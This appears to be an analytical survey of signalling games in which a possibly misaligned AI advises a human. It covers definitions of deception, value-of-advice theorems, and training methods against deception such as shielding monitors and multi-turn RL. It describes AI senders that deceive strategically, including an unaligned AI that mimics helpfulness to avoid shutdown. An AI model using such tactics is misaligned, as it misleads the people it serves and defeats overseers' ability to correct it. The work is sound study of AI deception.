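# Whether deceptive AI advice can leave a human better off than no AI, in signalling games

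## The game, the comparison with no AI, and what counts as deception

A signalling game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. One player, the sender, knows something that the other player, the receiver, does not. The sender sends a message, the receiver reads it and acts, and both care about the result. Economists have studied such games for more than forty years, usually with people in both roles, such as a seller and a buyer, a lobbyist and a politician, or a prosecutor and a judge.

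In more recent work, the sender is an AI and the receiver is a human. Only the AI has seen the data, and its goals may differ from the human's, so it can have a reason to misinform. An AI that misleads now and then can still leave the human better off than having no AI. Whether it does depends on the details of the game, and published results range from a clear gain for the human to a clear loss.

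### The game and its payoffs

Chance picks a state $\theta$, the fact that matters for the decision. Before any advice arrives, the human holds a probability $p(\theta)$ for each possible state; these probabilities are the prior. The AI observes $\theta$ and sends a message $m$. The human reads $m$ and chooses an action $a$. Two payoff functions then score the outcome, $u_H(\theta,a)$ for the human and $u_A(\theta,a)$ for the AI. Neither function contains $m$, so messages cost nothing to send and affect the payoffs only through what the human does. (Some models add a cost of lying, which changes the results.)

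Misalignment here means that the AI and the human have different payoff functions. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), a benchmark that casts language models as the sender, states the difference in the prompt. The state is a number $\omega$, the human's action $a$ is a number between 0 and 1, the human's payoff is $-(a-\omega)^2$ and the model's is $-(a-\omega-b)^2$. With $\omega = 0.4$ and a bias $b$ of 0.2, the human's payoff is highest when the human chooses 0.4 and the model's is highest when the human chooses 0.6, so the model gains if the human overestimates the state.

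A smaller example is enough to illustrate most of the ideas. A human is thinking of buying a used car, which is either sound or faulty. The human knows only that 30 per cent of cars like this one are sound, while the AI has inspected the car. The human scores 1 for buying a sound car or passing up a faulty one, and 0 otherwise. The AI scores 1 whenever the human buys, whether the car is sound or faulty. The payoffs and the 30 per cent prior are the same as in the prosecutor and judge example that opens *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011).

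### What the human could get without the AI

A human with no adviser acts on the prior alone. The best expected payoff available that way is the no-advice value:

$$V_0 = \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, u_H(\theta,a)$$

For the car, buying is right with probability 0.3 and declining is right with probability 0.7, so the human declines and $V_0 = 0.7$.

With the AI present, let $\sigma(m\mid\theta)$ be the probability that the AI sends message $m$ in state $\theta$, and let $a(m)$ be what the human does on reading $m$. The value of advice is the human's expected payoff with the AI, minus $V_0$:

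$$\sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \sum_{m} \sigma(m\mid\theta)\, u_H(\theta,a(m)) \;-\; V_0$$

A positive value means that the human is better off with the AI than without it. This is a modest standard, because the human may still do worse than with an honest AI, which in the car example would give the full payoff of 1 and a value of 0.3. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, use the same no-AI baseline for a human who guesses a string of bits with help from a misaligned AI, and call it the prior-only utility.

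The formula for $V_0$ assumes that no third party is involved. If a rival or an attacker is present and behaves differently when there is an AI, the prior no longer determines what the human would have got without the AI. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, therefore solve the same game twice, once with the AI and once without, and compare the human's payoffs. If no third party reacts to the AI, this comparison gives the same result as using $V_0$.

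### Updating on a message

Suppose the AI labels every sound car "sound", and labels each faulty car "sound" with probability 2/7 and "faulty" otherwise. The human knows this rule. How much should the label "sound" raise the human's confidence that the car is sound?

Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the human's probability for a state after reading the message:

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{"sound"}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{2}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.5} = 0.6$$

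For example, suppose that 30 of 100 cars are sound and 70 are faulty. All 30 sound cars and 20 of the faulty ones are labelled "sound", so 30 of the 50 cars with that label are sound. The other 50 cars are labelled "faulty", and all of them are faulty.

The human now buys when the label is "sound" and declines when it is "faulty". Out of every 100 cars, this is the right choice for 30 sound cars and 50 faulty ones, so the expected payoff is 0.8 and the value of advice is 0.1. The AI persuades the human to buy the other 20 cars, which are faulty. The human is still better off than with no AI, because the label "sound" also leads to 30 good purchases that the human would have declined based on the prior alone.

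The result depends on how often the AI mislabels faulty cars. If it mislabels three in seven, the posterior probability that a car labelled "sound" is sound drops to exactly 0.5, the payoff to 0.7 and the value of advice to zero. At four in seven, the posterior is about 0.43, and a human who knows the rate stops buying, which keeps the value at zero. A human who doesn't know the rate and keeps buying makes the right decision on 60 cars out of 100, for a value of −0.1. If the AI labels every car "sound" and the human always believes it, the value is −0.4.

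Under Bayes' rule, the human's posteriors average out to the prior whatever the rate. At two in seven, the human's belief is 0.6 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages to 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction on the beliefs that a sending rule can produce in a rational receiver. An AI can therefore change a rational human's beliefs a great deal, but it can't raise or lower them on average.

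### Equilibrium, babbling and commitment

The rule above came from nowhere. Would an AI that scores 1 for every sale actually follow it? The usual way to answer is to look for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium: a sending rule, a way of responding to messages and a set of beliefs, such that the AI does its best given the human's responses, the human does the best that those beliefs allow, and the beliefs follow from the sending rule by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. (For a message that the AI never sends, it does not apply, and the definition leaves the belief open. This will matter in a moment.)

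The two-in-seven rule fails the test because, if the human buys on "sound", the AI gains by putting that label on every faulty car. The label then no longer distinguishes sound cars from faulty ones, so the posterior stays at 0.3 and the human declines every time. If the human would also decline on seeing the label "faulty", this outcome is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. The human's payoff is then $V_0$.

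So far the AI has chosen its message after seeing the car, and no earlier promise binds it. Economists call this cheap talk. Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, and some also have informative ones. Bayesian persuasion, introduced by Kamenica and Gentzkow, changes the timing. The sender commits to a sending rule before seeing the state, and the receiver knows the rule. An AI that could commit like this would do much better than babbling, because it could hold its rate of mislabelling at three in seven, the point at which the human is just willing to buy. Kamenica (2019) notes that persuasion gives the sender more commitment power than other models of communication do. *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel, 2026) describes the same contrast as one between players who move simultaneously and a leader who announces a policy to a follower.

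### Why deception is hard to define here

In everyday speech, an AI that labels a faulty car "sound" is deceiving the buyer, but it is hard to call this deception within the model. Under the two-in-seven rule, 60 per cent of the cars labelled "sound" are sound, and a human who knows the rule believes that a car with this label has a 60 per cent chance of being sound. In equilibrium, a message's meaning depends on how it is used, so a rational receiver's beliefs are calibrated even though some messages lead to bad purchases.

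Zack M. Davis's blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* illustrates the puzzle with fireflies. A firefly enters a patch of forest that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. At first only mates flash, so a flash means a mate. Then a predator evolves the same flash. On a natural definition of deception, a signal is deceptive if it lowers the receiver's probability for the true state and benefits the sender. The predator's flash initially fits this definition, because it lowers the prey's probability for "predator" from 1/6 to 0 when a predator is there. After the prey adapt, however, a flash means "mate" with probability 2/3 and "predator" with probability 1/3. The predator's flash now raises the probability of the true state from 1/6 to 1/3, so it no longer counts as deceptive under the definition, even though it still lures prey.

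A commenter on the post replied that the definition uses the wrong probability. The flash also raises the probability of a mate from 1/3 to 2/3, which is what brings the prey closer. The commenter offers a clearer example. A seeker is looking for something that lies north, east, south or west with equal probability. Two thirds of witnesses help, and one third try to hinder. A hostile witness who knows that the thing is in the north points south. The seeker's probability for "north" rises from 1/4 to 1/3, because the witness might be hostile. But the probability for "south" rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks the wrong way. Any definition that only checks whether the true state became more likely than it was under the prior would fail to count this witness as deceptive, which seems like a good reason to want a different definition.

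### Four definitions

The oldest idea is that misleading someone means telling them something false, which Sobel (2020) makes precise in *Lying and Deception in Games*. If a message has an accepted meaning of the form "the state is in this set", it is a lie when the actual state is outside the set and true otherwise. This definition does not depend on the audience, its beliefs or the consequences. A vague message, such as "the car is either sound or faulty", is true but not the whole truth.

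Because the definition depends only on accepted meanings, a message can be a lie and still be informative. Sobel proves that one can permute the messages in any cheap-talk equilibrium and get another equilibrium with the same actions in the same states. If an AI called every sound car "faulty" and every faulty car "sound", and the human knew of the swap, the AI would always be lying, but the human would still learn which cars were sound. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, also stress the reverse case, in which an honest report can deceive. If every seller inflates valuations by the same amount, buyers subtract that amount and nobody is fooled. A seller who then reports the true valuation leaves buyers with too low an estimate.

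Sobel's definition of deception looks at beliefs instead. A message is deceptive in a given state if the sender had another message available that would have left the receiver closer to the truth. Write $\mu(\cdot\mid m)$ for the receiver's beliefs after message $m$. Then $m$ is deceptive in state $\theta$ if some other message $n$, after which the receiver gives $\theta$ a positive probability, satisfies

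$$\mu(\cdot\mid m) = q\,\mu(\cdot\mid n) + (1-q)\,\rho$$

with $q$ below 1 and $\rho$ a belief that gives the true state no chance at all. In words, the beliefs after $m$ are the beliefs after $n$ diluted with something entirely wrong. For a faulty car under the two-in-seven rule, the label "faulty" would have made the human certain of the truth. The label "sound" leaves a belief of 0.4 in "faulty" and 0.6 in "sound", which is the accurate belief with weight 0.4 and the completely wrong one with weight 0.6. So the label is deceptive, even though the human's beliefs are perfectly rational.

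The definition also counts the hostile witness as deceptive, since pointing north would have given "north" a probability of 2/3. This result depends on comparing the message with others the sender could have sent. Sobel considers using the prior as the benchmark instead, but rejects it for two reasons: a message could then count as deceptive without influencing the receiver's beliefs, and a sender could end up with no message that avoids deception. The two benchmarks also give different results for partial disclosure. An AI that discloses half of what it could disclose improves on the prior, so it deceives by Sobel's standard but not by the alternative. The value of advice, by contrast, is measured against the prior. Sobel calls a message damaging if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision, so the label "sound" on a faulty car is damaging, even though the AI that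 issues it is worth 0.1 to the human compared with no AI. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether deceptive advice can help disappears once the baseline is specified.

Unlike Sobel's formal definition, the one in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) includes a motive. It starts from a philosophical account on which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one does not hold oneself. The paper defines belief and intention through behaviour, which avoids the question of whether an AI has a mind. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition was true and would have acted differently had it known the proposition was false. An agent intends an effect if the effect was its reason for acting, meaning that it would have acted differently had the effect already been assured. The sender deceives the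 target about a false proposition if the target believes it, the sender does not, and the sender intends to bring about the target's decision.

The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target never attacks. A weak signaller would rather retreat and defends only to prevent an attack, so it deceives the target. The definition of deception excludes innocent errors such as a submarine crew's accurate message arriving garbled, or a tennis umpire calling a ball in because it looked in.

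In the war game, a target who never attacks is right with probability 0.9, the same as if it had acted on the prior alone. The deception in this game meets a careful definition, yet it leaves the target no worse off than silence would. The same is true of the shutdown game in an earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022). An AI is aligned or unaligned with equal probability, and the human would like to shut it down only if it is unaligned. In equilibrium, both kinds of AI behave helpfully and the human never shuts either down. The human's expected payoff is 0, the same as from acting on the prior, although a human who could see which kind of AI it was would get 1.

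The intention test has a problem in the car example that it doesn't have in the war game. An AI that cares only about the sale, and can send either label without penalty, has no reason to prefer one once the sale is certain, so it is unclear whether it "would have done something else". Adding a small reward for accurate labels resolves this, and labelling a faulty car "sound" then counts as deception in the full sense.

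Kazıklı and colleagues classify whole policies, while the other definitions judge single messages. A policy is fully revealing if each state gets its own message. It hides information truthfully if it groups states by a fixed rule, as when an AI labels both bad brakes and a bad engine "faulty". It is noninformative if the message is independent of the state. It is a misinformation policy if it randomises so that some state can lead to two different messages, one of which another state can also produce. The two-in-seven rule is a misinformation policy because a faulty car can get either label and a sound car can get one of them. The classification doesn't depend on motive or on the literal meaning of the labels, so an accurate "sound" label on a sound car is as much a product of the misinformation policy as a false one on a faulty car.

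The table shows the same event, an AI labelling a faulty car "sound", in different circumstances. It assumes the slight reward for accuracy.

| Circumstances | Lie | Deceptive in the sense of Sobel | Deception in the sense of Ward and colleagues | Misinformation policy in the sense of Kazıklı and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI does this to 2 faulty cars in 7; the human knows, and buys | yes | yes | yes | yes |
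| As above, but the label is a code with no accepted meaning | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The AI does this to 4 faulty cars in 7; the human knows, and declines | yes | yes | no | yes |
| The AI labels every car "sound"; the human knows, and ignores all labels | yes | no | no | no |
| The AI labels every car "sound"; the human believes every label | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the last two rows the AI does the same thing, but in one it harms nobody and in the other the human loses 0.4 per car, the worst result in the example. Classifying the policy does not distinguish these cases, because they differ only in what the human believes. The third row shows how a belief differs from a decision. The label leaves the human less sure of the truth than the other label would have, but the human still turns the car down and so, on the behavioural test, never believed that it was sound.

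No single definition suits every purpose, so this section uses three terms. A lie is a message that is false in its agreed literal meaning, whether or not it misleads anyone. Deception is sending a message in order to give the receiver a belief that the sender knows to be wrong or less accurate. This combines the motive in Ward and colleagues' definition with Sobel's treatment of accuracy as a matter of degree. Kazıklı and colleagues define a misinformation policy as a sending rule that mixes states at random.

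### Three positions

The literature contains three answers to whether a human is better off with an AI that may deceive than with no AI. They rest on different assumptions about how far the human's and the AI's interests overlap, whether the AI can commit to a policy, and what the human knows about that policy.

On one view, a human who understands the AI's policy and is free to ignore its advice cannot expect to do worse than $V_0$, and expects to do better whenever some message improves the decision, even if other messages deceive.

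If the AI profits from the human's mistakes, the human gains nothing from its advice, because the AI has no reason to send anything useful. Kazıklı and colleagues prove a result of this kind for zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

The remaining view is that the human can end up worse off with the AI, either by trusting it more than its record warrants or because other people change their behaviour once it is there. Mattsson and colleagues construct games in which other people's changed behaviour leaves the human worse off even though the AI is fully informed and on the human's side.

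## The case that a human gains from advice that can be ignored

The human can still take the action that would have been best without the AI, whatever message the AI sends. A human who understands the AI's sending rule will switch only when a message makes another action better in expectation. This is the whole argument for the first position. It does not depend on the AI's goals, honesty or competence, so if it works, it also applies to an AI that lies deliberately and skilfully.

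### Why the human gets at least $V_0$

Write $\mu$ for a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and let $V(\mu)$ be the best expected payoff for a human who holds that belief:

$$V(\mu) = \max_a \sum_\theta \mu(\theta)\,u_H(\theta,a)$$

At the prior, $V(p) = V_0$, the value without advice. The proof compares $V_0$ with the average of $V$ over the beliefs that the AI's messages produce, in three steps.

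$V$ is convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. For any fixed action, the graph of expected payoff against belief is a straight line (or a plane, with more than two states). The human picks the best action at each belief, so the graph of $V$ follows whichever line is highest there, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can only bend upwards. In the car example, let $\mu$ be the probability that the car is sound. The expected payoff is $\mu$ from buying and $1-\mu$ from declining, so $V(\mu)=\max(\mu,1-\mu)$, which is V-shaped with its lowest point at $\mu = 0.5$.

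As noted earlier, the posteriors average to the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of message $m$ times the posterior for $\theta$ given $m$ equals $p(\theta)\,\sigma(m\mid\theta)$. Summing over all messages gives $p(\theta)$, because the AI sends some message in every state (silence counts as one).

Jensen's inequality completes the proof. For a convex function, the average of its values is at least its value at the average:

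$$\sum_m P(m)\,V(\mu_m) \;\ge\; V\Big(\sum_m P(m)\,\mu_m\Big) = V(p) = V_0$$

In equilibrium the human holds the correct posterior after every message the AI sends and responds optimally, so the left-hand side is the human's payoff. Messages the AI never sends have probability zero, so they don't affect this payoff. Under the two-in-seven rule, $V$ is 0.6 after "sound" and 1 after "faulty". These average to 0.8, the payoff found earlier.

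Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, use the same elements to study AI advice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give a shorter argument that information a decision-maker can ignore has a value of at least zero. Let $a_0$ be the best action at the prior. After each message, the best response has an expected payoff at least as high as that of $a_0$. The payoff of $a_0$ averaged over all messages is $V_0$, so the average payoff from responding optimally to the messages is at least $V_0$.

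The guarantee holds after each message, since acting on the posterior is never worse in expectation than sticking to $a_0$, but it doesn't hold in every state. The buyers of the 20 faulty cars labelled "sound" would have done better to ignore the label, but they can't tell their cars from the 30 sound ones with the same label.

The mathematician David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives it as an equivalence between three conditions on two sources of information:

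- The second source is a garbled version of the first, meaning that one could produce it by adding noise to the first source's messages without looking at the state.
- Any strategy that is possible with the second source is also possible with the first.
- Every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior and payoffs, likes the first source at least as much as the second.

Sending the same word every time gives the buyer no information, just like having no AI, and it is a garbled version of any sending rule. Having an AI is therefore at least as good as having none. The two-in-seven rule is a garbled version of honest labelling, because one can produce it by changing honest "faulty" labels to "sound" two times in seven. The deceptive AI therefore ranks between no AI and an honest AI for any buyer who knows its rule, whatever the buyer's payoffs.

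Two deceptive AIs may have no such ranking. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves that if one source is not a garbled version of another, it is strictly more useful in some decision problem. For example, out of 100 cars, the two-in-seven AI causes 20 bad purchases, while an AI that labels every faulty car correctly but calls one sound car in three "faulty" causes the human to miss 10 sound cars. A buyer who minds both errors equally prefers the second AI, but a buyer who minds missing a sound car four times as much as buying a faulty one prefers the first.

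### When the human gains something

The bound "at least $V_0$" allows for a gain of zero. De Lara and Gossner (2019), in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, show that the value of information is positive if and only if no single action is optimal after every message the sender sends.

If one action is optimal after every message, the human could take it without reading the messages, so they add nothing. If no action is optimal after every message, then $a_0$ must be strictly worse than some alternative after at least one message. The human gains by switching to that alternative after that message, and loses nothing by keeping $a_0$ after the others.

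It follows that a message can change the human's beliefs and still be worth nothing. This already happened in the car example when the AI mislabelled three faulty cars in seven, because declining was then a best response to both labels. De Lara and Gossner have an example with a wider range of useless messages. There are two states and three serious options:

| Option | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Best when the probability of state 2 is |
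|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on state 1 | 3 | 0 | at most 1/3 |
| Play safe | 2 | 2 | between 1/3 and 4/5 |
| Bet on state 2 | 0 | 2.5 | at least 4/5 |

Suppose the human starts at 1/2. An AI whose messages move this belief to 0.35 or 0.65 is informative, but the human plays safe either way and gains nothing. If the messages move the belief to 0.2 or 0.8, the human bets on state 1 after the first message and expects 2.4 instead of 2. After the second message, playing safe is still as good as any other choice, so the advice is worth 0.2 on average. An AI that is useless to a human with a settled choice can still help one who is wavering. A human who starts at exactly 1/3, undecided between betting on state 1 and playing safe, gains from even a tiny shift in belief.

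The value of advice also depends on what else the human knows. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects 0.1 per cent of patients, and an AI that flags 70 per cent of the sick and 1 per cent of the healthy. A flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5 per cent, a 65-fold increase. If treatment makes sense only at a much higher probability, the doctor does not treat and the flag is worth nothing. But suppose the doctor's own examination is equally accurate and independent of the AI. Neither positive result alone would justify treatment, but when both point to the disease, its probability is 83.1 per cent, which may well be enough to treat.

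### A betting game with an adviser that sometimes misleads

The argument so far shows that deceptive advice can help. A small game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows how much it can help when the AI has no commitment and does whatever gives it the highest payoff.

The state $X$ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the human scores 1 for betting on the right number and 0 otherwise. Without the AI, any bet is right a third of the time, so $V_0 = 1/3$. The AI sees $X$ and names a number. With probability 0.9, its payoff is highest when the human bets correctly, and with probability 0.1, when the human bets on the next number up from $X$, counting 0 as the number after 2. The AI knows which goal it has, but the human knows only the probabilities.

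Suppose the human always bets on the number that the AI names. The AI can then choose the bet, so it names $X$ when it has the first goal and the next number up when it has the second. It gets its preferred outcome every time, so it has no reason to deviate.

Is the human right to follow? If the AI names 2, the state is either 2, because the AI reported it accurately, or 1, because the AI shifted it up. All three states are equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule gives

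$$P(X=2\mid \text{"2"}) = \frac{\tfrac13\times 0.9}{\tfrac13\times 0.9+\tfrac13\times 0.1} = 0.9$$

State 1 gets the remaining 0.1 and state 0 gets nothing. Betting on 2 is best, and the same reasoning applies to the other two messages. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, so following the AI is an equilibrium.

In this equilibrium, the AI deceives the human in 10 per cent of bets by naming a number it knows to be wrong so that the human will bet on it. In these bets, the human's probability for the true state falls from 1/3 to 0.1. Sobel's formula does not strictly apply, because the false message also correctly rules out a state that the honest message would have left open. The human still bets correctly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without the AI. An honest AI would raise the human's accuracy by 67 percentage points and this one raises it by 57, so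 the human keeps 85 per cent of the possible gain.

The result depends on the probability $\epsilon$ of the second goal. After any message, the human assigns probability $1-\epsilon$ to the named number and $\epsilon$ to the number below it. Following the message is therefore optimal as long as $\epsilon \le 1/2$. The table shows what happens if the AI keeps the same sending rule throughout.

| Probability that the AI misleads | Accuracy if the human follows | Accuracy if the human bets one below | Best choice |
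|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | follow |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | follow |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | bet one below |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | bet one below |

At 1/2 the human is still right half the time, which beats 1/3, because every message rules out one of the three states. Above 1/2 the human would do better to correct for the shift. The last two rows describe a human facing an AI whose behaviour is fixed, for instance because its training is over. They do not describe an equilibrium, because an AI free to choose its messages would change them once the human corrected for the shift.

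The human doesn't need to know $\epsilon$ precisely to benefit. Following the advice is the best response for any $\epsilon$ up to one half, and a human who always follows it does worse than with no AI only if $\epsilon$ exceeds two thirds.

### Removing the deception through training

Sahbane and colleagues built the game to test ways of training an AI not to deceive. The first method comes from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022). Farquhar and colleagues call parts of the world "delicate" if they are easy to manipulate and it is hard to write down a reward for influencing them well. A person's political beliefs are an example. The method scores an action only by the effects that do not pass through the delicate parts. To compute the reward, it sets the delicate variables to the values they would have had if the AI had taken some default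 action. The AI then gains nothing by changing them, although it may still change them as a side effect.

In a signalling game, the delicate variable is the receiver's decision, so the method cuts the link from the AI's message to that decision during training. This works well in the war game, where a weak signaller would otherwise pretend to be strong. The signaller scores 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for choosing the action that suits its type. With the link cut, its choice affects only the score of 1, so a weak signaller learns to retreat. The receiver can then tell the types apart and makes the right decision every time, up from 90 per cent of the time.

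In the betting game the same method fails, because the AI's whole reward depends on the human's bet. Once training removes that influence, every message earns the AI the same reward, so it has no incentive to report the true number rather than any other. The AI stops deceiving the human, but it also stops providing the information that made it useful.

The alternative is shielding, in which a monitor blocks any new policy that breaks a safety rule. Training starts from a policy the designers know to be safe. Whenever the algorithm finds a higher-scoring policy, it checks every combination of state and goal, and rejects the policy if the AI would deceive the receiver in any of them, by the definition of Ward and colleagues. In both games, shielding produced the best policy that does not deceive. In the betting game, this policy is always to name the true state.

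Sahbane and colleagues report performance only as "optimal", "optimal-honest" or "sub-optimal". The accuracies below follow from the rules of the betting game.

| Training method | Does the AI deceive? | Human's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 1/3 |
| No safeguard | yes, in 10% of bets | 0.9 |
| Influence on the human removed | no | 1/3 |
| Shielding | no | 1 |

The comparison supports the first position in an unexpected way. A safeguard that prevents deception by removing all of the AI's influence can leave the human worse off than the deception did.

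Sahbane and colleagues call this work a proof of concept. Each game lasts one round, the receiver is a fixed rule rather than a person, and anyone can work out the best policies by hand. The betting game has only six combinations of state and goal, so it is easy to check them all, but this would quickly become infeasible in a larger problem. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and nobody has shown that it reliably reaches a good one. The deception check requires a complete model of the game, which nobody has for a language model talking to a customer.

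A later experiment avoids some of these limits by penalising false beliefs instead of blocking influence. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to play a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. The training rewarded persuasion and penalised "belief misalignment", which measures how far the conversation moves the buyer's beliefs about the house away from the truth. A seller can reduce this penalty by informing the buyer, so the method does not push it towards useless messages.

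Without this training, the instruction-tuned model had a task reward of 0.53 and a misalignment score of 0.49. The most effective training method cut misalignment by 77.6 per cent, to 0.11, but the task reward was lower, at 0.40. Abdulhai and colleagues describe this as no significant sacrifice in performance, which seems generous for a drop of about a quarter, although rewards varied widely between conversations. Supervised training on filtered dialogues gave the seller a better trade-off, as it lowered misalignment to 0.25 and left the reward almost unchanged at 0.52.

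So training can reduce deception in free conversation while leaving the AI with most of its influence. The experiment did not address whether a human would be better off. The buyer was another language model with no instructions to be suspicious, and the reward measured the seller's success, not the quality of the buyer's decision.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee of $V_0$ is a theorem, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an assumption. There are four that matter.

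The human must have a correct model of the AI, which means calculating posteriors from the sending rule the AI actually uses. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and some related measures of loss, the human's realised gain equals the value of the AI's information if used perfectly, minus a penalty for misusing it. The penalty is the average loss between the ideal response and the actual one. Suppose the human has to estimate the probability that a car is sound, scored by squared error. Under the two-in-seven rule, the labels are worth 0.09. A human who takes "sound" as proof estimates 1 where the right answer is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.08 and the net gain is 0.01. If the AI instead mislabels three in seven faulty cars, the information is worth 0.06 and the penalty is 0.15, so the same human would be better off without the AI.

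The guarantee also requires that consulting the AI be free. If reading its advice takes time or money worth $c$ to the human, the payoff can fall to $V_0 - c$. A human who knows $c$ and can decline to consult the AI keeps the guarantee, since it makes sense to consult it only when the advice is worth more than $c$. The betting AI would be worth consulting whenever $c$ is below 0.57 of the value of a correct bet.

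The third assumption is that nobody else reacts to the AI's presence. Kazıklı and colleagues note that sharing more information never hurts members of a team with a common goal but can hurt players whose goals differ. The human in the two-player game avoids this problem by moving last. No one responds to the human's choice, so a known sending rule is equivalent to a measuring instrument with a known error rate. With a third player, the action $a_0$ may no longer give the human the same payoff as it did without the AI. This happens in the games of Mattsson and colleagues, where an attacker who knows about the AI changes tactics.

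Finally, the human's other information must stay the same. The proof allows the human to have private knowledge, and the "prior" is then whatever the human believes before reading the message. It does not cover a human who reads the advice and then decides how much to investigate. Chen and colleagues study this case and find that final decisions can get worse on average, because advice can make the human confident enough to skip a valuable check. Their smallest example has three states. They prove that advice cannot make decisions worse on average when there are only two states, as in the car example, for any payoffs and a broad class of investigation costs.

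## The case that an opposed adviser is worth nothing

A human who can ignore the AI gets at least $V_0$. If the game is zero-sum, so that the AI gains exactly what the human loses ($u_A(\theta,a) = -u_H(\theta,a)$ for every state and action), the human gets exactly $V_0$ in every equilibrium, and the value of advice is zero.

### Why the human gets exactly $V_0$

The previous section proved the lower bound, so the remaining step is to show that the AI can hold the human to $V_0$.

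Take any equilibrium and any message $m'$, and suppose the AI switches to sending $m'$ in every state. The human can't see the switch and still responds with $a(m')$. The human now takes the same action in every state, and no single action earns more than $V_0$ on average:

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u_H(\theta,a(m')) \;\le\; V_0$$

In a zero-sum game, this switch gives the AI at least $-V_0$. The AI can't gain by switching in equilibrium, so its equilibrium payoff is at least $-V_0$ and the human's is at most $V_0$. The argument still works if the human responds to $m'$ by randomising, because the average payoff over several actions can't exceed the payoff from the best one.

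Only the last step of the argument depends on the AI's goals. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) proves that in any cheap-talk game, whatever the sender wants, transmitting no information minimises the receiver's best attainable payoff. An opposed sender has a reason to minimise that payoff, while most senders do not. Ward and colleagues cite earlier work, from the 1980s and 1990s, on zero-sum "deception games", in which the deceiver's best strategy is to distort a signal so thoroughly that the target learns nothing from it.

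### Guessing a coin

Suppose the AI sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails", and the human then guesses how it landed. If the guess is right, the human scores 1 and the AI scores −1. If it is wrong, both score 0. Without the AI, the human is right half the time, so $V_0 = 1/2$.

Suppose the AI lies with probability $x$, whichever way the coin lands. A human who follows the AI guesses correctly with probability $1-x$, and one who does the opposite guesses correctly with probability $x$. If the human knows $x$, an AI that lies 70 per cent of the time is as useful as one that lies 30 per cent of the time. An AI that always lies is as useful as an honest one, because the human can always be right by guessing the opposite of what it says.

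Constant lying can't be an equilibrium here, because if the human reverses every message, the AI does better by telling the truth. If the AI tells the truth, the human does better by believing it, and then the AI does better by lying again. The cycle stops only when neither side can gain by changing. If the AI lies at a fixed rate and the human believes it at a fixed rate, both rates must be one half.

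The game has other equilibria, such as one in which the AI always says "heads" and the human guesses heads regardless. In all of them, exactly half of the AI's statements are true. As in the car example, $V(\mu)$ is lowest at a belief of one half, which here is the prior, so any message that changed the human's belief would raise the average payoff above $1/2$. The messages must therefore be independent of the coin, and a statement independent of a fair coin is true half the time. With a six-sided die, a lie from a known liar rules out only one number, which raises the human's chance of guessing correctly from 1/6 to 1/5. If an opposed AI names each number equally often whatever the roll, it lies five times in six, and the human's chance remains 1/6.

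The zero-sum result means that an opposed AI's advice has no value, but its messages can still carry information when the prior is lopsided. Suppose that in the used-car example, where the car is sound with probability 0.3, the seller is replaced by a saboteur who scores −1 whenever the human decides correctly. The saboteur labels every sound car "sound", along with four in seven faulty cars. At that rate, as before, the human declines whatever the label, so the saboteur has nothing to gain by changing its labels, and this is an equilibrium. The human has learned something about the car but still gets 0.7, the same as with no advice.

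### Committing to a rule in advance

So far the AI has chosen its message after seeing the state. A seller benefits from committing, before seeing the state, to a rule for which message to send. Does an opposed AI benefit too?

Kazıklı and colleagues prove that it does not. In their Theorem 3, a sender with payoff $-u_H$ commits to a rule, the receiver knows the rule, and it is optimal for the sender to reveal nothing. The proof starts from the fact that, at any belief, the human's best action is the AI's worst. The AI's expected payoff as a function of the human's belief is therefore $-V(\mu)$. Since $V$ is convex, $-V$ is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, and Jensen's inequality now runs the other way:

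$$\sum_m P(m)\,\big(-V(\mu_m)\big) \;\le\; -V(p) = -V_0$$

The right-hand side is what the AI gets by saying nothing, so no sending rule can do better. The saboteur gets −0.7 from silence, −0.8 from mislabelling two faulty cars in seven and −1 from honesty. (Mislabelling four in seven also gives −0.7, because it never changes the human's decision.)

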